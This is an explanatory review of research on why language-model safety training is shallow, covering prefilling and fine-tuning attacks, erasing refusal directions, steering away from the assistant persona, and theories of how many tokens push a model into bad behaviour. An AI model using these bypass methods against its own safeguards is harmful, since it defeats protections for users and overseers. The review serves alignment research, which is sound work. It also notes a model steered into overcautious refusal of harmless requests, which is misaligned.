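Qi and colleagues' term for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens is *shallow alignment*. To measure it, they collected harmful answers to the same 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then showed each answer to a chat model and its base model, one token at a time, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

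KL at position k = D( P_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, this divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. The later value is above zero, so training also changed the predictions for later tokens, though by less.

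Some of this fall could occur without shallow alignment, because later tokens are often easier to predict. When two models both assign nearly all their probability to the same token, their predictions can't differ much.

A *prefilling attack* gives more direct evidence because it measures behaviour. The attacker supplies the first tokens of a compliant answer, and the model continues from there. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens. Llama 2's chat version gave a harmful answer 42% of the time when given five harmful tokens and 57% of the time when given 40.

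Later models had the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that starting a response with 25 harmful tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. These figures may overstate the harm, because the researchers counted a response as a failure if the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase, even if those tokens were harmless.

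### A worked example

Two numbers are enough to show why depth matters. Let r be the chance that a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, and let c be the chance that it returns to a refusal after a compliant opening. If a refusal always continues once it has started, then

chance of a harmful answer = (1 − r)(1 − c)

Here are two invented models with the same score on an ordinary safety test:

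| | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal (r) | 99% | 90% |
| Returns to a refusal after a compliant opening (c) | 5% | 90.5% |
| Harmful answers in an ordinary test | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Harmful answers after a forced compliant opening | 95% | 9.5% |
| Harmful answers after training lowers r by 4.6 in log-odds | 47.6% | 8.7% |

Forcing a compliant opening makes r irrelevant, so only c protects the model. Many other prompt attacks work by lowering r. For example, some attackers use an algorithm to search for text they can add to the request to make an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. A persona or a long series of examples of compliance could have the same effect.

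Qi and colleagues also attribute the success of repeated sampling to shallow alignment, since some samples will happen to start without a refusal. The example doesn't fully support this, because both models would have about a 60% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 100 tries.

### Fine-tuning and the first few tokens

Shallow alignment could also explain why so little fine-tuning can undo refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples and tracked each token position separately. At first the model assigned very low probabilities to the opening tokens of the harmful answers but predicted the later ones fairly well. The opening tokens therefore produced the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

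Fine-tuning on harmless data showed a similar pattern. Training on database queries raised attack success to 13.6% within ten updates, but only to 14.9% after more than 600. For summaries of conversations, the figures were 22.1% and 25.5%. The paper suggests that the chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. Correcting that habit took large updates to the opening tokens, which may also have damaged the habit of opening with a refusal.

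One of the study's control experiments supports this explanation. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates cut attack success from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on database queries, and from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on summaries. The model learned both tasks just as well. Much of the damage from harmless data in this study therefore came from the abrupt start of training. The gradual start did not protect against the 100 harmful examples, which still raised attack success to 89.4%.

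Limiting how much fine-tuning on harmful examples could change the first five tokens kept the attack success rate at 4.6%. But the attack still succeeded 55.2% of the time against a version of Llama 2 trained to return to refusal after a harmful start. Harmful fine-tuning can lower c as well as r, so a model with deeper safety training isn't necessarily safe from an attacker who can change its weights.

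### Why training mostly changes the opening

Qi and colleagues trace shallow alignment to the training data. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't write a harmful paragraph and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

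In the worked example, the incentive becomes very weak. Raising c by ten percentage points lowers the shallow model's rate of harmful answers by only 0.1 points, because just 1% of its answers have a compliant opening. Huang and colleagues derive a general formula in which the effect of a change at any position depends on the probability that the model produces the text before it.

**When harm is already decided.** Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a related result for training that minimises

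λ × expected harm + D(P ‖ P_base)

where λ sets how much harm counts against staying close to the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young shows that the part of the harm gradient that comes from position t is

average over earlier text of Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The second term describes how the weights would have to change to make a token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training gets no signal from that position. For example, if the first five tokens completely determine whether an answer will be harmful, positions from the sixth onward contribute nothing to training, and the model's predictions there stay close to those of the base model. Shallow alignment is therefore the best solution under this objective rather than a failure of training.

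The proof assumes that harm depends only on the finished text. The result about staying close to the base model also requires a small λ and a particular mathematical form for the model. In practice, the opening of a response rarely determines completely whether the whole response is harmful. Even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of Llama 2's answers weren't judged harmful. For such cases, a weaker version of Young's result shows that the gradient at a position shrinks as the choice of token there has less effect on harm.

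**When later tokens are already predictable.** *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for supervised fine-tuning and DPO that doesn't depend on when harm is decided. The proof starts from *autoregressive consistency*, the paper's term for a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. Formally, it assumes that after some position the base model gives every correct next token in the training answers, both refusals and harmful answers, a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small.

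A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. As with the rate of safe responses, a small change to a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount, so training barely changes near-certain predictions. Lyu and colleagues extend this to the whole vocabulary and show that the gradient of the late predictions is at most C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the first update.

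The paper then repeats the argument for each later update. The first update hardly changes the late predictions, so they remain nearly certain, and the second update hardly changes them either. The argument requires limits on the size and curvature of the gradients and a small total amount of training. Under these conditions, the finished model differs from the base model mainly in the opening of its responses.

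The proof's weak point is its assumption of near-certainty about the next token. Lyu and colleagues tested this assumption on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 50%, which is too low for the bound in the proof to restrict anything. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption, but argue that 50% is high for ordinary language, where many different words could come next.

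A rough calculation shows how much weaker the soft version is. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. An opening token at 1% gets a push of 0.99, only about twice the 0.5 that a later token at 50% gets, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. The average over later tokens may include both nearly certain tokens and open choices, but the proof alone doesn't explain why the measured change is so concentrated.

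Bach and colleagues propose that the training signal weakens along the response. In their account, early tokens affect every later prediction while late tokens affect few, so the weights behind early tokens receive gradients from more positions. The signal would then become too weak for safety training to finish changing the later part of a response.

To find where safety training was incomplete, one study counted "base-favoured" tokens, those with a higher probability in the base model than in the chat model. In harmful contexts there were about 45 at the start of a response and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. These counts are poor evidence of incomplete learning, because a chat model that had learned nothing from training would be identical to its base model and have no base-favoured tokens. A higher count may instead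 mean that training changed more. The two models also came from different releases (Llama 3.1 and Llama 3), which could account for some of the differences.

Their second experiment is more informative. While the chat version of Llama 3.1 generated a response, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. This cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on tests of general ability changed little. The method exaggerates changes that post-training had already made, so it would have had no effect on the later tokens if post-training had left them untouched. The model therefore probably still leaned toward safety after a harmful opening, but too weakly to affect what it wrote.

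Some newer training methods change more than the first few tokens of a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, but little change on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model assess a request before it commits to an answer, and the safety-trained version differs most from the version without safety training near that later decision. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 nearly three times as much as ordinary DPO does. Shallow alignment therefore depends on the training data and method, and is avoidable even in models that write one token at a time.

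### Signals of harm deep in a response

A model that continues a harmful answer may no longer represent the harm, or it may still represent it without acting on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the *assistant header*, the formatting tokens that mark where the assistant's turn begins. In safety training, refusals come directly after these tokens. The researchers inserted the header again midway through harmful and harmless answers and read the model's internal activations there.

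Researchers trained linear probes on about 30,000 conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens through the first 500 tokens of each answer. Probes that read the inserted header separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy across several families of models, and probes that read the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse. In Llama 3.1, the harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the request but became easier to separate at the header as the answer went on.

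A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. After several hundred tokens, a harmful answer contains plenty of evidence of harm, and a classifier might find that evidence even in the activations of a model with no safety training.

In their other test, which needed no trained classifier, the researchers inserted the header into a harmful answer and let the model continue for up to 20 tokens. Even after 500 harmful tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95%, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from at most 1.3% to between 79% and 94% on four sets of requests. Gemma refused at most 0.6% of the questions in seven ordinary benchmarks, so it hadn't simply become more likely to refuse everything.

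This is good evidence that shallow alignment is mainly a failure to act on information the model still has. It also fits the idea that refusal depends on position, because the header makes the following text look like the start of a new turn, where the model has learned to refuse. In one DeepSeek model, inserting the header was less effective, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers. That model apparently represented the harm but had no strong tendency to refuse, even at the start of a turn.

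The signal also survived fine-tuning. After 1,000 updates on harmless instructions, the probe still detected over 99% of Gemma 2's harmful answers 100 tokens into the answer, and after harmful fine-tuning it detected about 90%. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the signal just before the answer, but the two results are compatible because a probe partway through an answer can use the harmful text as well as the request. Both fit the routing account, in which fine-tuning breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

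Any-Depth Alignment builds a defence on these results. At regular intervals, it checks the answer by either inserting a header and letting the model continue from it or applying the probe. It stops the answer if it finds a refusal or a sign of harm. The probe version cut the average success rate of four kinds of prompt attack to below 3%. The model can still produce a few harmful tokens before a check, and anyone who runs it on their own computer can switch the checks off.

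*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and doesn't show that post-training affects only style.

### Whether shallowness favours harm

Shallow alignment explains why a small push can have a large effect, but it doesn't by itself explain why harm should be the easier direction. The results with forced openings suggest that harm isn't easier. Opening with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the log-odds of a harmful response by 4.6 in the base version of Llama 2. Opening with forty harmful tokens raised them by about 4.5 in the chat version, if it started from the 1.5% that Qi and colleagues measured before fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the models and the lengths of the openings differ, but it gives no sign that a harmful opening has a stronger effect than a refusal.

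The theories are also mostly symmetrical between harm and safety. Lyu and colleagues assume that a base model continues refusals as consistently as harmful answers, and they measured the same rise in probability for both. Rewarding harm instead of penalising it in Young's objective would reverse the gradient but leave it at zero in the same places, so a model trained this way to be harmful should be just as shallow as one trained to be safe.

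Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning results fit this prediction, because the harmful examples also changed the opening tokens most. Repairing such a model may only require changing the opening again, which could be why a single refusal was enough to restore safety in *Safety at One Shot*. The pattern also extends beyond safety. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes earlier research in which almost all the differences between base and chat models were in linking words, polite phrases and safety disclaimers.

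Lyu and colleagues placed a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time, so even a long refusal doesn't keep a model safe. This shows that the latest text can outweigh the opening. It also seems to suggest that models are easier to push toward harm than away from it, but testing that would also require the reverse, with a short refusal placed inside a harmful answer. The inserted header comes closest to that test, and it often made models refuse.

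An attacker's clearest advantage is being able to force a compliant opening every time, while a developer has to identify which requests are harmful before forcing a refusal.

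## Where safe behaviour sits in activations and weights

Forty harmful tokens and a short apology both push a model's response in one direction, but they aren't opposite pushes of the same size. Researchers can match the two directions more closely inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called *activations*, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Activation steering* adds a chosen vector to these points while the model runs:

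h′ = h + m v

where h is the activation, v is the vector and m is the strength. Changing m from +1 to −1 moves the activation the same distance in the opposite direction. Prompts and training sets rarely have such an exact opposite.

Moving activations equal distances in opposite directions doesn't guarantee equal effects on behaviour. But Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of steering and in-context examples add up in log-odds. If that holds generally, equal and opposite vectors should shift the log-odds by about the same amount in each direction, and a clear difference would suggest a real asymmetry. Very strong steering garbles a model's text, so a fair test needs a check that the answers still make sense.

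### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gave them a *refusal direction* for each model. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

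In Llama 2 7B, the default system prompt partly made up for erasing the direction. Attacks succeeded 79.9% of the time without a system prompt and 22.6% with it. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

These experiments show that refusal can be reduced or induced, but they don't show which is easier, because the two tests used different operations and different kinds of requests. The researchers erased a direction to reduce refusal of harmful requests, and added a vector to induce refusal of harmless ones.

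Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes how researchers refined the picture in 2025 by finding families of directions that can each control refusal, and by separating a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. This separation fits the evidence from Cao and colleagues that a model can lose refusal while keeping much of its recognition of harm. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in a DeepSeek reasoning model.

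Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted eleven directions from different kinds of refusal, such as those of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't perform. Many of these directions were far from parallel. They then steered three models on 200 prompts, 100 that deserved a refusal and 100 that didn't, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. In Gemma 2, each direction raised refusal to at least 92% in both groups. The choice of direction affected the wording of the refusals much more than which requests the model refused.

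Steering along these directions therefore controls how often a model refuses, but doesn't make it better at choosing what to refuse, so it affects safety only indirectly.

Erasing gave less uniform results. Erasing a single direction removed 0% to 74% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model and the category. Erasing a direction built from all eleven categories removed 70% to 87%. Several signals may each be able to trigger a refusal, so adding one is enough, while removing one leaves the others in place. If so, refusal would be easier to switch on than off, at least with a single narrow direction.

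### Vectors that change refusal by accident

Steering vectors can affect refusal even when they target something else. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models along ordinary traits such as openness and sycophancy. Without an attack prompt, the success rate of harmful requests usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple attack prompts, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

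The researchers explain this by the angle between each vector and the refusal direction. In one of the attack settings, this angle accounted for at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but for almost none in the smallest. Attacks succeeded more often when the vector pointed partly against refusal, and less often when it pointed partly along it. The vector for hostility to LGBTQ people pointed partly along refusal, so steering with it made the models look safer, although an attack success rate can miss harm of that kind.

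The two maximum changes are similar in size, but they come from different vectors and conditions. Li and colleagues also summarised each vector by the change in attack success between its strongest negative and strongest positive settings, which does not show whether the two halves of the range differ.

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can still weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found this with steering vectors meant to make a model more compliant or make it write in a particular data format. The damage may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method that learns which part of a vector degrades safety and removes it, while keeping the vector's intended effect.

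### Between the assistant and other characters

Refusal is only one part of how an assistant behaves. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the whole assistant character from other characters. They had three models play 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The *assistant axis* runs from the average of these role activations to the activations for the model's default behaviour.

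The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of the main dimension on which the roles differed, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine dimensions. A model this close to the end can hardly become more assistant-like, and almost any change of character makes it less so. This resembles the limited room near the end of a behavioural scale, but it appears in the activations.

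Moving away from the assistant persona doesn't necessarily mean moving toward harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, distance from the assistant in one turn correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next (0.39 to 0.52).

Lu and colleagues also steered models toward and away from the assistant while prompts told them to play harmful characters. The prompts alone produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Steering toward the assistant reduced harmful answers substantially. Steering away increased them only slightly, but at the upper end of that range there was little room for an increase.

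In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) ran a similar test from a better starting point. They prompted Qwen3-32B to play an amoral character and gave it 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests.

| Steering | Strength | Harmful assistance | Change in log-odds |
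|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% | |
| Toward the assistant | +0.75 | 22.9% | −1.26 |
| Away from the assistant | −0.50 | 57.7% | +0.27 |

The push toward the assistant was stronger, so the two shifts aren't directly comparable. If the effect were proportional to strength, a push of +0.50 would have changed the log-odds by about −0.84. That is still three times the shift in the other direction, so harm was not the easier direction in this test.

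However, the 51.1% baseline already reflects a prompt that pushed the model toward a harmful character, so more steering in that direction may have had little further effect. Steering away from the assistant can also degrade the text, and an incoherent answer wouldn't count as useful help. The result applies to one model under one attack.

A developer can also steer along the axis in only one direction. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, at a level typical of the assistant, and raised any activations that fell below it to that minimum. This *activation capping* cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Capping changes nothing when the model already behaves like the assistant, so it avoids some of the drawbacks of constant steering.

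### Persona features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, and some of those resemble characters. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that controlled emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models.

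Researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. The bad advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those related to refusal, empathy and identifying as an assistant.

The researchers then steered about 30 features per model and measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, each answered 30 times. They excluded settings that made more than 10% of answers incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers from roughly zero to 62%, compared with a maximum of 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most effective feature in Qwen2.5 reached only 16%. About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, while randomly chosen ones almost never did.

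Steering also worked in the other direction. The researchers took models that fine-tuning had made misaligned and strengthened a feature that the bad advice had weakened.

| Model, trained on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 1.3% |

Adding one vector reversed nearly all of the measured misalignment, as a small amount of good training data did in GPT-4o. Misalignment was harder to reverse in the models trained on bad security advice.

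The two directions didn't always depend on the same feature. When Vetter and colleagues subtracted the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, this didn't consistently repair those models. A model can apparently become misaligned in several ways, and subtracting a feature helps only if that feature is part of the problem. This makes steering less useful as a perfectly matched test, because the exact opposite of a harmful push may not be the best push toward safety. The results also don't establish which direction is easier, because the researchers searched for the most effective features and strengths separately for each direction, and the aligned models started so close to zero that their log-odds are very uncertain.

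### When the default does the work

An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, report what looks like a large asymmetry in favour of safety. They tested *diffusion language models*, which fill in a row of blanks over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They used three methods to push the models toward either toxic or non-toxic text. The methods succeeded 80% to 92.5% of the time when the target was non-toxic text, but only 3.5% to 30% of the time when it was toxic.

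Most of this difference could come from the models' default behaviour. If a model writes toxic text 10% of the time, a method that does nothing will score 90% on the non-toxic target and 10% on the toxic one. It is more informative to compare how often the text was toxic under each target, assuming that every output counted as one or the other:

| Method | Toxic text when aiming for toxic | Toxic text when aiming for non-toxic |
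|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| Activation steering | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Changing token scores | 15.4% | 7.5% |

Activation steering seems to have backfired, since the models wrote toxic text more often when the target was non-toxic than when it was toxic. The other two methods worked, but their rates of toxic text differed by only 13 and 8 percentage points between the two targets. An and Han suggest that instruction tuning made the models resist toxic text. That may be true, but they didn't report how often the unsteered models wrote toxic text, so their results don't show how far each method moved the models in either direction.

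### An asymmetry without harm

Models can be much easier to steer one way than the other even when neither outcome is harmful. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) extracted directions that separate languages and used them to switch the language a model writes in. It tested many layers and steering strengths, and counted an output as a success if it was mostly in the target language and not too repetitive.

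Steering toward English succeeded more often than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. In Qwen 3.5 9B, steering succeeded in 82.5% of outputs toward English and 6.6% toward Chinese. The difference was smaller in Gemma 4 12B, at 34.5% and 20.9%. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction consistently succeeded more often.

The Chinese tests may have overstated success toward English because they scored outputs by their share of Chinese characters, so an output in neither language could count as English. But the English–Spanish tests used a language classifier and showed the same pattern, with success rates about twice as high toward English as toward Spanish.

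English probably has this advantage because it dominates the models' training data, although Srivastav didn't test that explanation. If it is right, differences in how often things appear in training data can produce a large asymmetry, so researchers who find one between safe and harmful behaviour can't assume that harm is the cause. In one small Qwen model, erasing the language direction near the end of the network cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, apparently because the model reverted to English. Erasing the refusal direction may similarly return the model to answering, the more common behaviour.

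Yoo and colleagues found a related pattern in the assistant axis. The smaller a language's share of web pages, the further the model's default state in that language was from the assistant end of the English axis (a rank correlation of 0.83). The assistant persona may therefore be less firmly established in languages with less training data, but the amount of post-training in each language could also explain the correlation.

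### Sharp directions in the weights

Unlike steering, safety training changes the weights. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that this change is small and mainly affects how a model processes unsafe requests. Safe and unsafe requests then form separate clusters in the activations, and jailbreaks work by making an unsafe request look more like a safe one.

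Fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety. This is surprising if safety depends on such a small change, because unrelated training should rarely affect it. If 1,000 directions matter for safety in a model with 3 billion weights, a random update would, on average, put only one three-millionth of its squared length into those directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the damage.

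They measure the loss of safety by the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' responses to safety-related prompts. For a small change in the weights, Δ, this loss is approximately

½ Δᵀ F Δ

The *Fisher information matrix*, F, describes how quickly the model's responses change as the weights move in each direction. In a *sharp* direction, even a small movement changes the responses a lot. Their theorem requires three conditions:

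- The loss depends almost entirely on a small number of sharp directions.
- At the start, fine-tuning moves the weights almost at right angles to those directions.
- As the weights move, the slope of the fine-tuning loss turns toward those directions.

An invented model with two weights shows how the third condition works. Let x be a weight that the new task needs and y the weight that safety depends on. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

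L = −x − cxy

At the start, only changing x reduces this loss, so training doesn't change y. Once x has grown, increasing y also reduces the loss. After training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. The safety loss is proportional to y², and therefore to t⁴. A defence that checked only the first update would miss this increase.

The same reasoning implies that, in general, drift into the sharp directions grows with the square of training time t, and the safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so the loss grows with t⁴. If training moves into the sharp directions from the start, as harmful fine-tuning may do, the loss begins immediately but grows only with t².

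| Training time | Drift, starting at right angles | Safety loss, starting at right angles | Safety loss, moving straight in |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2t | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 4t | 16 | 256 | 16 |

Each column is relative to its own value at time t. When fine-tuning starts at right angles, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, so damage too small to notice at one check could be serious by the next.

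### How far the theory reaches

The fourth-power law is a lower bound for early training, and the theory doesn't define how long "early" lasts. It models training as a smooth, continuous path instead of a series of noisy steps. The main proof also assumes that the original model gives exactly the ideal distribution of responses, though Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions would be enough. They call the loss of safety inevitable, but that follows only if all three conditions hold.

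The experiments test parts of this. In two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, a few directions accounted for most of the sharpness, as the first condition requires. However, the sharpness estimate came from 100 safe answers. If each answer contributed one gradient, the estimate could contain at most 100 sharp directions out of 4,096 for any model.

They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sharp directions. This score mostly separated harmless datasets from damaging ones when training adjusted all the weights, but not when it used LoRA. They didn't measure the third condition directly because that would have taken too much computing power, and the main experiments didn't test whether the loss grows with t⁴.

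Some results fit the theory poorly. LoRA training on mathematics problems or summaries of conversations barely changed Llama's average harmfulness score, which went from 1.11 to 1.10 on a five-point scale. The theory also predicts a slow start, but when Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on database queries, nearly all the damage came within the first ten updates. That looks more like an immediate push into the sharp directions, although an attack success rate and a KL divergence needn't rise together.

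The theory also doesn't predict that models drift toward harm. Its loss measures any departure from the original responses, so it would also rise if a model became far too cautious. The same proof would apply to a model trained to be harmful, if its harmful behaviour depended on a few sharp directions. Further training on unrelated data would then erode the harmful behaviour at the same rate. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning misaligned models on mathematics problems or database queries.

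## Theories that trace the asymmetry to pretraining

Three theories use pretraining to explain why fine-tuning would favour harm, which the theory of sharp directions does not explain. A base model learns from an enormous collection of text that includes insults, lies and crime fiction, and post-training adds much less. If the harmful patterns remain after post-training, restoring them may take less effort than suppressing them did.

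### A model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

The Behavior Expectation Bounds framework scores every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and defines a model's alignment as the average score of the next sentence it writes. It treats the model as a mixture of a bad component, P₋, and a good one, P₊, where α is the bad component's share before the model has read any prompt.

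Any model can be split this way, because its training text came from many sources and those sources can be sorted into two groups. The important assumptions are that the bad component keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, and that its writing stays recognisable. Formally, the sentences it writes must be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average log ratio of at least β per sentence, however much text came before.

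A prompt leaves both components as they are but changes their weights. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of P₋ after the prompt = log(α / (1 − α)) + log(P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt))

If the prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad component, each sentence adds at least β on average to that component's log-odds, so a component with prior weight α reaches even odds after at most about log(1/α)/β sentences. The Bayesian formula that Arora and colleagues fitted to long prompts uses the same arithmetic, with demonstrations in place of sentences.

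The calculation also works with tokens. Suppose the bad component has a share of one in a million and each token adds 0.1 to its log-odds. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so about 138 tokens bring it to even odds.

| Bad component's share at the start | Tokens needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 |
| 1 in a million | 138 |
| 1 in a billion | 207 |
| Zero | No number is enough |

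Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 69 tokens. The main theorem turns this into a guarantee. If α is above zero, there is a prompt of length

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

that brings the model's average score down to within ε of the bad component's highest possible average. With ε at 0.1, the two extra terms add 37 tokens to the example. Drawing many answers and keeping the best-behaved one doesn't help much either. Choosing from 1,000 answers adds log(1,000)/β to the guaranteed length, which is another 69 tokens.

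### Testing the mixture on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model to make disagreeable statements, and used it as the bad component. They gave the ordinary chat model longer and longer passages by the disagreeable copy. The ordinary model's predictions moved toward the copy's, and the ordinary model's behaviour changed within about three sentences. Adding the default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

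Estimates of α ranged from about one in 66 million to one in ten trillion across the behaviours tested. A few sentences were still enough, because each added between 5 and 20 to the log-odds.

These numbers are rough, partly because the researchers used the ordinary chat model in two incompatible roles. To estimate β, they treated it as the good component, and its predictions stayed far from the disagreeable copy's however long the passage was. To test for a change in behaviour, they treated it as the whole mixture, and the distance shrank toward zero. The test measured opinions and attitudes, which may respond to prompts differently from refusals of dangerous requests.

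Wolf and colleagues suggest that safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to bring out. The estimate of β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the base model. Suppose a base model's bad component starts with a share of one in a hundred, and its log-odds rise by 0.02 per token. It would reach even odds after about 230 tokens. If training cut the share to one in a million but raised the gain to 0.1 per token, it would take only about 138.

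They leave this as a conjecture, and it conflicts with the many-shot experiments, in which ordinary safety training barely changed how much a model learned from each example. But the two kinds of study measure the effect of text differently, so the conflict doesn't rule out the conjecture.

### The same algebra in reverse

Bayes' rule does not itself favour harm. If the *good* component started with a share of one in a million and each token of good text added 0.1 to its log-odds, 138 such tokens would bring it to even odds.

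Wolf and colleagues rely on this effect in two of their theorems. When a developer puts an aligning prompt at the start, the attack length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. With their estimates for agreeableness, each aligning sentence adds about 1.5 sentences to the attack, plus a term that grows more slowly. If the model refuses the first request in a conversation, the refusal also shifts the odds toward the good component, because it becomes part of the model's context. An attacker who spreads the attack over several turns therefore needs more text in total than one who uses a single prompt.

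The theory could still predict that models are easier to push toward harm if bad text shifted the odds more than good text does. A typical sentence from the bad component shifts them by D(P₋‖P₊), and a typical sentence from the good one shifts them back by D(P₊‖P₋). These two numbers can differ because KL divergence isn't symmetric. But the researchers estimated the effect of a sentence using only text from the disagreeable model, so their experiments don't show whether the numbers do differ.

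### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023) argues in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a popular essay on the forum LessWrong, that training a model to have some property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. This could explain why the two numbers differ. The essay is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games, and appeared shortly after some users of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had reported hostile replies.

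Nardo also treats a chatbot as a mixture, in this case of all the characters who might plausibly have written its lines so far. A prompt that describes a helpful assistant fits a character who really is helpful, but it also fits one who is only pretending. The essay gives three reasons to expect the pretender:

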